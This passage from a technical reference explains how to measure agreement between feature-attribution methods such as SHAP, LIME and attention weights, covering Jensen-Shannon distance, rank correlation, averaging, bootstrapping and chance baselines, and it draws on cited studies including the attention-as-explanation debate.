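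Rounding errors cause a smaller version of the problem. On a computer, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3, so features that should tie can get different ranks. Rounding the scores to, say, ten decimal places before ranking prevents this.

### When all scores are zero or equal

An attribution can consist entirely of zeros, for example when DiCE finds no altered record that changes the prediction, or when the model's output is the same for every copy of the student's record that LIME generates. The scores then can't be converted to shares, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. Smoothing would give each of the 420 features an equal share, as if the method had found them all equally important when it had found nothing. The distance from a list that gives a share of 0.1 to each of ten features would then be 0.96.

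When either list of scores is all zeros, it is more honest to record the Jensen-Shannon distance as undefined and count how often this happens. Cases where both lists are all zeros are best counted separately. The two methods then agree in the sense that neither found an important feature, but a distance of 0 would make this look like agreement about which features matter.

If all scores are equal but not zero, the Jensen-Shannon distance can be computed as usual. For example, the distance between (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) is 0.58. Rank correlation is still undefined, because every feature has the same average rank. With no variation in the ranks, the numerator and denominator are both zero in the formulas for ρ and τ-b.

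SciPy warns about constant lists. In *python scipy scipy stats spearmanr returning nans*, a question on a programming forum, comparing (0, 0, 0) with (1, 2, 3) returns "nan" ("not a number"). A commenter suggests checking whether the largest and smallest values differ by less than a tiny tolerance, since rounding errors can make a constant list look variable.

Replacing the missing correlation with 0 would be wrong, because 0 means that two orders are unrelated, and a constant list has no order. Two identical constant lists would also get a correlation of 0, even though the distance between them is 0. Ordinary attributions can give a constant list when the comparison covers only some of the features. If a teacher chooses five features she can influence and LIME selected none of them, LIME's scores for those five are all zero and ρ is undefined.

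### Rules and what to report

| Case | Jensen-Shannon distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Some zeros in either list | Use the shares without smoothing | Use ρ with average ranks, or τ-b |
| A feature limit in only one method | Remove the limit or apply it to both | Remove the limit or apply it to both |
| Many tiny scores in uncertain order | Leave them as they are | Set them to zero below a threshold fixed in advance |
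| All scores equal but not zero | Calculate as usual | Undefined |
| All scores zero | Undefined | Undefined |

A report should include the feature limit, the tie rule, any threshold or smoothing constant and the scale of the scores it was applied to, and the number of undefined comparisons for each measure. It should also show how sparse each method's explanations are, because a ρ of 0.26 means something different when one list has ten scores and the other 420 than when the lists are of similar length.

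The number of non-zero scores is the simplest measure of sparsity, but it counts a score of 0.0001 the same as one of 0.5. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses two alternatives. One is the fraction of scores with an absolute value of at least 0.1, which depends on the scale. If the scores were scaled to sum to 1, this fraction would be zero whether importance was divided equally among 11 features or among all 420. The other is the Gini index, which is 0 if all features have the same importance and approaches 1 as importance becomes concentrated in a few of them. For example, it is 0.98 if ten of 420 features have equal scores and the rest have zero. The Gini index is the better choice for comparing methods whose scores have different units, because it doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

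## Averaging over individuals

Most comparisons of two explanation methods cover many people, and analysts can summarise them in two ways. They can compute the rank correlation or the distance for each person and then average the results. Or they can average each method's attributions over everybody and compare the two averages. The choice can reverse the conclusion, as these importance shares for two students show:

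| | Quizzes | Delay | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, method A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ana, method B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ben, method A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ben, method B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average, method A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average, method B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

For each student, the two methods rank the features in opposite orders, so ρ is −1, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.53. The averages over the two students are therefore −1 and 0.53. But if each method's attributions are first averaged over the students, the two results are identical, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0.

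### Advice for one person or a policy for the group

Averaging the per-person results shows whether the choice of method matters for individuals. Ana's teacher would talk to her about quizzes after reading method A's explanation, but about study sessions after reading method B's. Comparing the two methods' averages shows whether the choice affects a conclusion about the whole group. A department deciding whether to redesign the quizzes or the study sessions would make the same decision with either method.

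Some policies still depend on individual explanations. If the department sends quiz reminders only to students whose explanation ranks quizzes first, it would send one to Ana under method A and to Ben under method B.

Schwarzschild and colleagues computed their agreement measures for each instance and averaged them over the test data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did the same in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* for methods that score training documents instead of input features. They object that many earlier evaluations show only whether two methods perform similarly on average, not whether they behave similarly on the same instances.

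In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, Ay Gul (2026) compared overall rankings instead. Her models infer the direction of a person's gaze from electrical recordings of eye movements. For each model, she calculated a single ρ between the SHAP and LIME rankings of 31 features. It was 0.83 for a random forest and 0.24 for a single decision tree. The high value suggests that the methods agree overall on which features matter to the random forest, but it doesn't measure how often they agree on individual recordings. The SHAP ranking also came from held-out recordings in general, while the LIME explanations covered selected recordings that the model had classified correctly, so part of any disagreement could come from the choice of recordings.

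With rank correlation, two methods can also agree on every individual but disagree on the averages. Suppose the model has only two features, quizzes and delay. Method A gives Ana shares of (0.9, 0.1) and Ben (0.4, 0.6), while method B gives Ana (0.6, 0.4) and Ben (0.1, 0.9). Both methods rank quizzes first for Ana and delay first for Ben, so ρ is 1 for each student. But method A's average is (0.65, 0.35) and method B's is (0.35, 0.65), so ρ for the averages is −1.

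Averaging the ranks instead of the shares prevents this reversal, because two methods that rank the features identically for every student also have identical average ranks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) similarly ranks the regions within each image and takes each region's median rank over the dataset, which makes the result less sensitive to unusually large raw scores. It then uses the Pearson correlation of these medians, because ranking them again would turn a tiny gap between two regions into a difference of one full rank. Averaging the ranks still hides the disagreement between the methods in the table, because every feature has an average rank of 2 under both.

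### Why averages look more alike than individuals

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't produce the second kind of contradiction. If analysts average importance shares, then

divergence of the averages ≤ average of the divergences

This follows from joint convexity, which Taneja (2004), in *Relative Divergence Measures and Information Inequalities*, proves for the Jensen-Shannon divergence when all shares are above zero. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves it for the Kullback-Leibler divergence with zeros allowed. That result carries over to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences from the midpoint. The midpoint of the averaged lists is the average of the individual midpoints, so the inequality holds for both Kullback-Leibler divergences and therefore for their average.

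The earlier guessing game, where a player sees one feature and guesses which list it came from, makes this intuitive. The average divergence is how much she learns from the feature when she knows whose explanation it belongs to, and the divergence of the averages is how much she learns when she doesn't. Knowing whose explanation it is can't make the feature less informative on average. For the students in the table, she learns 0.29 bits if she knows which student it is and nothing if she doesn't.

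The gap between the two sides of the inequality measures how much disagreement cancels out across people. In the two-feature example, the average divergence is 0.091 bits and the divergence of the averages is 0.066 bits, so about 72% of the disagreement comes from method A's consistent tendency to favour quizzes, and the rest cancels out. Nothing cancels if, for every feature, the ratio of method A's share to method B's is the same for all students.

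The inequality fails for the distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Suppose both methods give Ana (0, 0, 1), while for Ben one gives (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0). The distances are 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben, which average 0.5. The average attributions are (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the distance between them is 0.71. Someone who saw only 0.5 and 0.71 might conclude that the methods agree less about the group than about its members. But the average divergence and the divergence of the averages are both 0.5 bits, so the difference comes entirely from the square root.

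To compare the two procedures, it is therefore best to average the divergences and then take the square root. This gives 0.71 in the example, and the distance between the averages can never exceed this value. If a paper reports only the mean distance, its square root still gives a weaker limit, since a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. With base-2 logarithms, a mean distance of 0.3 guarantees that the averages are at most 0.55 apart.

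Averaging raw scores instead of shares can break the inequality for the divergence too. Suppose both methods attribute Ana's prediction entirely to quizzes and Ben's entirely to delay. Method A's scores add up to 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, and method B's add up to 0.1 and 0.9. The two methods give identical shares for each student, but their averaged raw scores have shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are 0.73 apart. Raw scores give more weight to students with large totals, and those students may differ between methods. Shares weight every student equally, so they are the better default. Raw SHAP scores are reasonable if the aim is to explain the largest deviations from the average prediction, but then both methods should use the same weight for each student.

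### What a mean hides

The mean ρ between two methods is 0 if they rank the features identically for half the students (ρ = 1) and in reverse order for the other half (ρ = −1). It is also 0 if the rankings are uncorrelated for every student (ρ = 0). In the first case, an analyst should look for what separates the two halves.

The standard deviation distinguishes these cases, since it is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The median may not, because with an even split the usual rule of averaging the two middle values gives 0 again. The 25th and 75th percentiles are more informative, at −1 and 1 for the divided class and both 0 for the other. A histogram also shows the difference and takes little space.

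The median is more useful than the mean when a few people have extreme values. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which compares the explanations of different models that make the same predictions, ρ has a mean of 0.57, a median of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The lower mean suggests a tail of pairs with very low agreement, and 18% of pairs have ρ below 0.3. Medians and other quantiles also avoid the trouble with square roots, because squaring the Jensen-Shannon distances doesn't change their order, so the person with the median distance also has the median divergence.

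Differences between subgroups often matter more than the overall spread. Suppose ρ averages 0.8 for the 800 students whom a model expects to pass and 0.1 for the 200 whom it expects to fail. The overall mean of 0.66 hides how little the methods agree on the students at risk, whose explanations the teacher will mostly read. Comparing each method's average attributions can hide this too, because a difference between the methods in one subgroup can cancel an opposite difference in another.

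It makes sense to choose the subgroups before seeing the results, based on who will use the explanations, because with enough subgroups some will have low agreement by chance. The means of small subgroups are also uncertain. If ρ has a standard deviation of 0.3 among 20 students, their mean ρ has a margin of error of about ±0.13.

### Should correlations be transformed first?

Some analysts average correlations with Ronald Fisher's transformation. They convert each ρ to

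*z* = ½ × ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

and then average the *z* values and convert the result back. For correlations of 0.2 and 0.9, this gives 0.68 instead of the ordinary mean of 0.55, because the transformation stretches the scale near 1 and −1.

Fisher designed his transformation for correlations estimated from samples. Such estimates have a skewed distribution when they are close to 1 or −1, and the transformation makes the distribution more symmetrical and its spread more stable. This helps when several samples estimate one underlying correlation. But Ana's ρ and Ben's ρ describe two different pairs of lists and don't estimate a common value, and the ordinary mean is easier to interpret.

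The transformation also fails at exactly 1 and −1, where *z* is infinite. These values are common when a model has few features. Even two random orders of three features are identical one time in six. Replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number doesn't solve the problem, because the average then depends on which number is chosen. If nine students have a ρ of 0.5 and one has a ρ of 1, the ordinary mean is 0.55. Replacing the 1 with 0.999 gives a transformed average of 0.70, and replacing it with 0.999999 gives 0.84.

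### People without a value

Some people have no ρ or no distance because their lists are constant or all zeros, and software differs in how it handles these missing values when averaging. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, `mean` returns `nan` if any value is missing, while `nanmean` leaves out the missing values without a warning.

Suppose ρ averages 0.6 for 85 students and is undefined for another 15. A report should give 0.6 as the mean for 85 of the 100 students. Counting the undefined values as 0 would wrongly lower the mean to 0.51.

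Missing values can also distort comparisons. If ρ is undefined for 15 students with LIME but for none with SHAP, the mean for a pair of methods that includes LIME covers fewer students than the mean for two versions of SHAP. Anyone comparing the means should also calculate them for only the students who have a value in every pair. Similarly, when attributions are averaged, a student for whom DiCE finds no altered record has to be left out of the other method's average too, so that both averages describe the same group.

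### Choosing whom to explain

Explaining everyone can be too expensive. At 30 minutes per student, the time reported earlier for counterfactual methods, 1,000 students would need 500 hours of computing. The margin of error of a mean for a random sample of *N* people is roughly

1.96 × standard deviation / √*N*

With a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 100 students gives a margin of ±0.06, which is enough for most purposes. The student-success study also used 100 students per course. Halving the margin would require 400 students. Estimating extreme quantiles requires larger samples than estimating the mean, since only five students out of 100 lie below the 5th percentile.

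In the earlier example, a random sample of 100 students would include only about 20 who are expected to fail. An analyst interested in that group could instead draw 50 students from each group. To get the overall mean, the analyst must then weight each group's mean by its share of the population. If the mean is 0.1 for students expected to fail and 0.8 for the rest, the correct result is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66, whereas the plain average of the 100 sampled students would be 0.45.

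Other ways of choosing people can bias the result. Confident or correct predictions may be easier to explain consistently, so a sample of only those can make methods look more alike. Choosing the instances where they disagree most makes the methods look less alike. Replacing each student for whom DiCE fails with one for whom it succeeds also biases the sample, which then contains only students whose predictions DiCE can overturn. Whatever the sample, both methods have to explain predictions for the same people.

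### Resampling people, not features

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of people. Suppose five students have ρ values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, with a mean of 0.4. The computer draws five values from this list at random and may draw the same one more than once. One such resample might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.54. After several thousand resamples, the range that contains the middle 95% of the means is a 95% confidence interval. Five students are too few for a reliable interval, but the steps are the same for 500.

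Bootstrapping a comparison of averages requires recalculating both average attributions for each draw. Random variation pushes the resulting distances up, because a distance can't be negative. For Ana and Ben in the table, half of the draws contain both students and give a distance of 0, while the other half contain the same student twice and give 0.53. The average over draws is 0.27, although the distance between the original averages is 0.

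Resampling the features would answer a different question, and usually a meaningless one, because the model's 420 weekly features aren't a random sample from a larger set that it might have used. Any given feature, including the most important one, would also be missing from about 37% of the draws, and features drawn more than once would create ties.

Standard p-values for ρ have a similar problem, since they are calculated as if the features were independent observations. Ay Gul reports p-values of 0.00000001 for the random forest and 0.19 for the decision tree. Many of her 31 features, such as the mean, median and quartiles of one channel, describe the same signal, so the ranking contains less evidence than 31 independent features would provide. The p-values also don't measure how much ρ would vary with other participants.

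Her data consist of 81,481 short recordings from only nine people. Recordings from one person tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make a confidence interval far too narrow. A bootstrap should instead resample people, keeping all of each person's recordings together. Likewise, a conclusion about other courses requires resampling whole courses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports that 35% of pairs have a ρ below 0.5, with a margin of 31 percentage points, and attributes that margin to real differences between datasets. More pairs from the same datasets would do little to narrow it.

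### A precise mean for patients who differ

A study of radiotherapy patients shows that the mean agreement between two attribution methods can be known precisely even when the methods agree poorly for an individual patient. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna et al., 2026) examines a model that predicts whether a patient will develop arm lymphedema, a swelling of the arm, after treatment for breast cancer. The model has 207 rules with an average of 3.5 conditions each. The paper's method scores each of 79 attributes by how often it occurs in the rules that apply to a patient and by how many of those rules contain it. The paper compares these scores with SHAP's for each of 3,670 patients.

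The mean ρ was 0.439, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.435 to 0.444. This interval is narrow because the sample is large, not because patients had similar values. The standard deviation was 0.138, and the middle half of the patients ranged from 0.353 to 0.539. If the values were roughly normally distributed, 95% of patients would be between 0.17 and 0.71, a range about 60 times as wide as the interval for the mean.

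More patients would narrow the interval but not the range. With only 100 patients, the interval would have been about 0.41 to 0.47, and a doctor could have predicted how closely the two methods would agree for the next patient almost as well.

The top five attributes show the same variation. For each patient, Umbrico and colleagues divided the number of attributes in both top fives by the number in either, which gave a mean of 0.362. No single patient can have this value, because two shared attributes give 0.25 and three give 0.43. The median was 0.43, so the two top fives shared three attributes for the typical patient.

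Large samples also make small differences between means easy to detect. When the researchers simply counted how often each attribute occurred in the applicable rules, the mean ρ with SHAP rose by 0.043 to 0.482. They correctly calculated the bootstrap interval for this difference from the differences within each patient, since both means came from the same people, and it excluded zero. Still, the difference is less than a third of the standard deviation between patients, and a doctor would hardly notice it.

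The spread may be partly due to ties in the rule-based scores. Attributes that occur in none of the rules that apply to a patient all get the same score, which limits how high ρ can be. The fewer attributes a patient's rules contain, the lower the limit, so some patients could have a low ρ mainly because few rules apply to them.

The bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty from the selection of patients. SHAP's scores also depended on a background of 30 randomly chosen patients. When the researchers repeated SHAP with five such backgrounds, its rankings for the same patient had an average pairwise ρ of only 0.592. Resampling patients keeps the original SHAP scores fixed, so the interval doesn't include this variation. Recalculating the mean ρ for each background would show how much the choice of background affects it. The interval also doesn't cover other hospitals or a retrained model.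 The patients came from the data used to develop the model, and Umbrico and colleagues say their intervals aren't meant to generalise to an independent clinical population.

The overall mean could also hide a difference between risk groups. The model classified 2,626 patients as negative and 1,044 as positive. An overall mean of 0.439 would be consistent with means of 0.50 for the negative group and 0.29 for the positive group. A doctor would probably discuss the explanations for the positive group at greater length.

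The analysis left out 507 of the 4,177 patient records because they lacked a usable rule-based explanation. If ρ had averaged 0.2 for these records, the mean over all 4,177 would have been 0.41, well outside the reported interval.

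## Judging whether a value is high and what agreement shows

For the radiotherapy patients, the mean ρ between SHAP and the rule-based scores was 0.439, with a very narrow interval around it. The narrow interval does not show whether 0.439 is high, and no general table of "weak" and "strong" values can settle that either. For a single patient, a ρ of 0.44 could easily arise by chance if the model had eight features, but hardly ever with 79. The value also looks better given that SHAP's own rankings, computed with different background samples, had an average ρ of only 0.592 with each other.

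Values from other papers are a poor standard for the same reasons. Sarpong and Commey cite a median ρ below 0.5 for the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared, but that figure covers four tasks with very different numbers of features. An analyst needs reference values for her own model, data and methods.

### How much agreement luck produces

Suppose one method ranks the features and another puts them in a completely random order. ρ is then 0 on average, but individual values scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of

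1 / √(*n* − 1)

With 8 features, the standard deviation of ρ across random orders is 0.38, and about 95% of random orders give a ρ between −0.74 and 0.74. With 420 features, the standard deviation is 0.049, and the range narrows to between −0.10 and 0.10. So a ρ of 0.6 for one student is weak evidence of agreement if the model has 8 features, because more than one random order in twenty gives a ρ at least that high. With 420 features, a random order would almost never do so.

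A value can also be clearly above chance without being high. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used Kendall's τ to compare two measures of how much each word in a text mattered to a model. For sentences from film reviews that the model classified as negative, τ averaged 0.40 and was statistically significant in 59% of cases. For hospital discharge summaries that the model linked to diabetes, τ averaged 0.38 and was significant in every case. The agreement was no better for the summaries, but they were much longer, at 1,858 words on average against 19. For τ, the standard deviation under random order is

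√(2(2*n* + 5) / (9*n*(*n* − 1)))

which is 0.17 for 19 words and 0.015 for 1,858. A significant correlation in a long list therefore shows only that the two orders have something in common.

Both formulas treat every order of the features as equally likely, which is unrealistic when features are correlated. The 420 scores in the course example come from 42 features measured in ten weeks. If a feature's ten weekly scores always sit next to each other in the ranking, a method is in effect ordering 42 blocks. The standard deviation is then about 1/√41, or 0.16, three times what the formula gives for 420 separate features. A ρ of 0.2 would be four standard deviations above zero by the formula but little more than one after this correction. The analyst can get a fairer reference by reshuffling whole features and keeping each one's weeks together, although correlations between different features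 would still make it understate how much agreement chance can produce.

Averaging over students doesn't remove this problem. If the students were independent, chance alone would produce a mean ρ within about ±0.07 of zero for 100 students and 8 features. But explanation methods tend to favour the same features for everyone. In the extreme case where each method ranks the features identically for all students, 100 students provide no more evidence than one.

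### Chance depends on concentration for the distance

The Jensen-Shannon distance has no counterpart to the formula for ρ, because the distance expected by chance depends on the shares themselves. Randomly reshuffling the shares (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) gives a root-mean-square distance of about 0.28 from the original list. For (0.85, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01), the figure is 0.71, because most of the importance moves to another feature unless the 0.85 stays in place. A distance of 0.35 is therefore worse than chance for lists like the first but far better than chance for lists like the second.

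The analyst doesn't have to simulate this. After a random reshuffle, each share in one list is equally likely to meet each share in the other, so

average divergence under reshuffling = (1/*n*) × the sum of *c*(*p*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ) over all *i* and *j*

where *c*(*a*, *b*) is the amount that a feature with shares *a* and *b* contributes to the divergence. The square root of this average is the root-mean-square distance. With 420 features the sum has 176,400 terms, which a computer adds up almost instantly.

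In the pair of charts at the start of this reference, one method divided the importance almost evenly, the other gave 85% to quizzes, and the Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.51. The methods rank the features identically, and no other arrangement of these shares would bring them closer, yet reshuffling one of the lists only raises the distance to 0.56. When one list is nearly even, changing which features receive the large shares in the other has little effect on the distance, which mostly reflects how concentrated each list is.

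For sparse explanations, the distance expected by chance also depends on how many features the model has. Suppose two methods each divide the importance equally among ten features and share five of them, which gives a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.71. If the model has 20 features, two random selections of ten would also share five on average, so 0.71 would be the chance level. If it has 420, they would share only 0.24 on average, for a root-mean-square distance of 0.99, and 0.71 would show much more agreement than expected by chance.

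### Three reference values to compute

Chance agreement marks the bad end of the scale, and a method's agreement with itself marks the good end. To measure self-agreement, the analyst explains the same prediction of the same model twice, changing only details that a user wouldn't think to specify, such as the random seed or the sample of background data. If two runs of KernelSHAP have a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.30, the same distance between LIME and KernelSHAP is no evidence that the methods differ. It makes sense to rerun both methods, since either could be the noisy one. A method with no random component, such as Integrated Gradients with fixed settings, always returns the same scores, so its distance of 0 from itself doesn't show how much difference is normal.

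Comparing two closely related methods is a more demanding test than comparing reruns, because the methods differ in procedure as well as in random numbers. KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP are one such pair for tabular data. For text, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP, an approximation of SHAP that builds on Integrated Gradients. On a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions, the mean τ between the two methods ranged from 0.65 to 0.97 across five datasets. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.55. A τ of 0.5 between two unrelated methods would therefore be about as high as one could expect on DistilBERT, but unremarkable on the BiLSTM.

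Two methods aren't necessarily suitable to compare just because they share a name. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their mean τ on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18.

The remaining reference value comes from a random model, meaning a statistical procedure for generating lists, not the model whose predictions the methods explain. The simplest procedure is reshuffling. Others keep some structure, for instance by only slightly disturbing a common order, so they set a stricter standard than pure chance.

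With invented numbers, a comparison of LIME and KernelSHAP on the course data might look like this:

| Comparison | Mean ρ | Root-mean-square distance |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, two runs | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP and reshuffled LIME | 0.00 | 0.75 |

LIME's ρ of 0.45 is about halfway between chance and a KernelSHAP rerun. Jensen-Shannon distances are better compared by their squares, which are divergences, and these put LIME 57% of the way from chance to a rerun. If the two KernelSHAP runs had been 0.50 apart, the same distance between LIME and KernelSHAP would have shown nothing about LIME.

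### Running SHAP five times

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how explanations vary when SHAP is rerun. It uses four datasets: German Credit (16 features), Diabetes (8), ACS Income (8) and Give Me Some Credit (10), which is used to predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. The researchers trained five types of model on each dataset, from decision trees to a transformer designed for tables. They kept each model fixed and explained every test record five times with KernelSHAP, drawing a new sample of 100 background records each time. Five runs form ten pairs, so the 9,000 test records of Give Me Some Credit give 90,000 comparisons for each setting.

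They measured the difference between two runs using the Euclidean distance between the raw SHAP scores, which captures changes in size, as well as the top-three Jaccard distance and rank-biased overlap. The Jaccard distance is the fraction of the features in either top three that are not in both. It is 0 if the two sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature changes, 0.8 if two change and 1 if all three do.

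To decide which values count as large, they built two random models. For the Euclidean distance, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among the features. They set the total *T* to 0.4, about the average in their data, and gave a fraction *s* of it, on average, to the leading third of the features. If *r* of the *d* features belong to this leading group, the expected squared distance between two random lists is

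2*T*²/(κ + 1) × (1 − *s*²/*r* − (1 − *s*)²/(*d* − *r*))

A larger κ (kappa) keeps the random lists closer to their average. Hwang and colleagues tried κ from 5 to 15 and *s* from 0.6 to 0.8, and used the square root of the lowest result as the threshold.

For the top three and rank-biased overlap, they used a Mallows model, which takes one order of the features and draws two randomly altered copies of it. Each additional discordant pair multiplies the probability of an order by *q*, so the copies stay close to the original when *q* is near 0 and are almost random when it is near 1. They tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and again took the lowest average distance as the threshold.

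The Euclidean distance exceeded its threshold in about 0% of comparisons for every dataset and model. With random background samples and the transformer, however, the top-three distance exceeded its threshold in 28% of comparisons for German Credit, 30% for Diabetes, 24% for ACS Income and 49% for Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, the figure ranged from 10% to 65% across all five models and three ways of sampling the background, including Compress Then Explain (CTE), a recent technique for choosing representative records.

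Many of these changes could be harmless swaps between third and fourth place. Hwang and colleagues therefore also checked the leading feature, again for the transformer:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Records whose leading feature changed in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

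With random background samples, a borrower in the Give Me Some Credit dataset who asked for the main reason behind a prediction would have had a 43% chance of getting a different answer from a second run. CTE reduced this to 32.0%, but on the two smaller datasets it made the leading feature slightly more likely to change between runs.

This is probably because many features have scores of nearly the same size. Small fluctuations can reorder these features while hardly changing the Euclidean distance. The order can change even when the model is confident. For one applicant in German Credit, the model estimated a 94% probability of bad credit risk, yet two of the five runs had no top-three features in common. Her credit history ranked from 3rd to 11th across the five runs. She was an extreme case. For the typical applicant in that dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least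 four of the five runs.

The contrast between 0% and 65% is partly due to the thresholds. For ten features, the Dirichlet formula gives a Euclidean threshold of 0.125, and other values in the chosen ranges would have raised it to as much as 0.21. In the same dataset, explanations with random background samples were on average 0.006 to 0.010 from one that used all the training data, so two runs can't have been more than about 0.02 apart on average. Two runs would exceed the Euclidean threshold only if they differed as much as two random divisions of the importance, which would be alarming. The top-three threshold is so low that any change in the set exceeds it, which means the figures of 10% to 65% are the proportions of pairs with different top threes. The changes in the leading feature are the most convincing result because they don't depend on a threshold.

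The study's reassuring figure also doesn't show that the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Hwang and colleagues didn't use, would be small. The Euclidean distance between raw scores is small whenever the scores are small. If one run gives a student scores of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002, and another gives her 0.002, 0.003 and 0.005, the Euclidean distance is only 0.004. The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.31, because it compares each score's share of the total.

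Larger background samples reduced disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the proportion of pairs with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. On German Credit, some disagreement remained even with the full training data, because KernelSHAP also samples combinations of features and the software's seed setting did not fully control that sampling. The variation therefore can't all be attributed to the background sample.

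Sparse explanations were even less stable. In a dataset on irregular heartbeats with 278 features, two runs of KernelSHAP, each limited to ten non-zero scores, shared only about five features. If LIME and KernelSHAP shared five of ten features on such data, an analyst might report a serious disagreement between the methods, even though two runs of KernelSHAP agree no more than that.

Stable reruns can also be misleading. Summarising the background data with K-Means, a clustering algorithm, made the runs almost identical. But for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the resulting top threes differed from the one computed with the full training data, compared with 6% for random samples. K-Means replaces the background data with a condensed version, so the runs consistently estimated a slightly different quantity. Reruns show how much noise to expect in a comparison, but a method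 with very little noise can still be far from the intended answer.

One run over the 9,000 test records took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so most analysts would rerun a method on only a random sample of people.

### The dispute over attention weights

Even agreement far above every reference value does not show that the explanations are right. Researchers argued about this in a dispute over attention weights that began in 2019. Many text models compute an attention weight for each word, then make their prediction from an average of the words' internal representations, weighted by these values. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, like importance shares, and researchers often displayed them as heatmaps to explain a prediction.

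Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should not be treated as explanations. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on BiLSTMs for classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

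For the correlation, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. The mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With leave-one-out scores, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. They acknowledged that irrelevant words could lower τ, but they had two good replies, which in effect provided reference values. The same irrelevant words should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. For a much simpler model that processes each word separately, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.48 to 0.84.

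They tested the other expectation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that were as far as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). With natural logarithms, the divergence can be at most 0.69, and for many texts they found weights close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", while alternative weights highlighted "was" without changing the prediction. The main exception was patients whom the model identified as diabetic, probably because those predictions depended on a few telltale words.

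Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand, so no single model would have produced them. A second explanation also doesn't make the original one false. And without a baseline for how much attention weights normally vary, nobody could tell whether the alternatives were unusually far from the originals.

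Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied that baseline by training eight models that differed only in their random seed. The weights were surprisingly stable on the film-review sentences, but they varied a great deal between seeds for patients without diabetes, which made the extreme alternatives for those patients much less impressive. Wiegreffe and Pinter also dropped two news datasets because a model that weighted all words equally did almost as well on them, and it makes little sense to ask whether attention explains a prediction that doesn't need it.

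They then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They largely succeeded, matching the original's performance on four datasets with an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, which corresponds to base-2 distances of 0.77 to 0.86. So alternative weights exist even for a coherent model, though they are less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

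In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. On longer film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. It did much worse with the alternative weights than with the originals on three of the four datasets. They concluded that the original weights contain information about which words matter. This seems right, but the test doesn't show that the weights explain the original model, because a word can help predict the answer even if that model didn't rely on it.

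The dispute remains unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both positions rested mainly on experiments. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that later formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and they propose a way to isolate the part of attention that affects the output.

The τ values and the divergences are easy to confuse. The τ values show whether attention agrees with other explanation methods, while the divergences show how far the attention weights can move without changing the prediction, which is a property of the model. Jain and Wallace called the required strength of correlation "an admittedly subjective question" and said that gradients were not the ground truth for judging attention.

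### When no method agrees with the others

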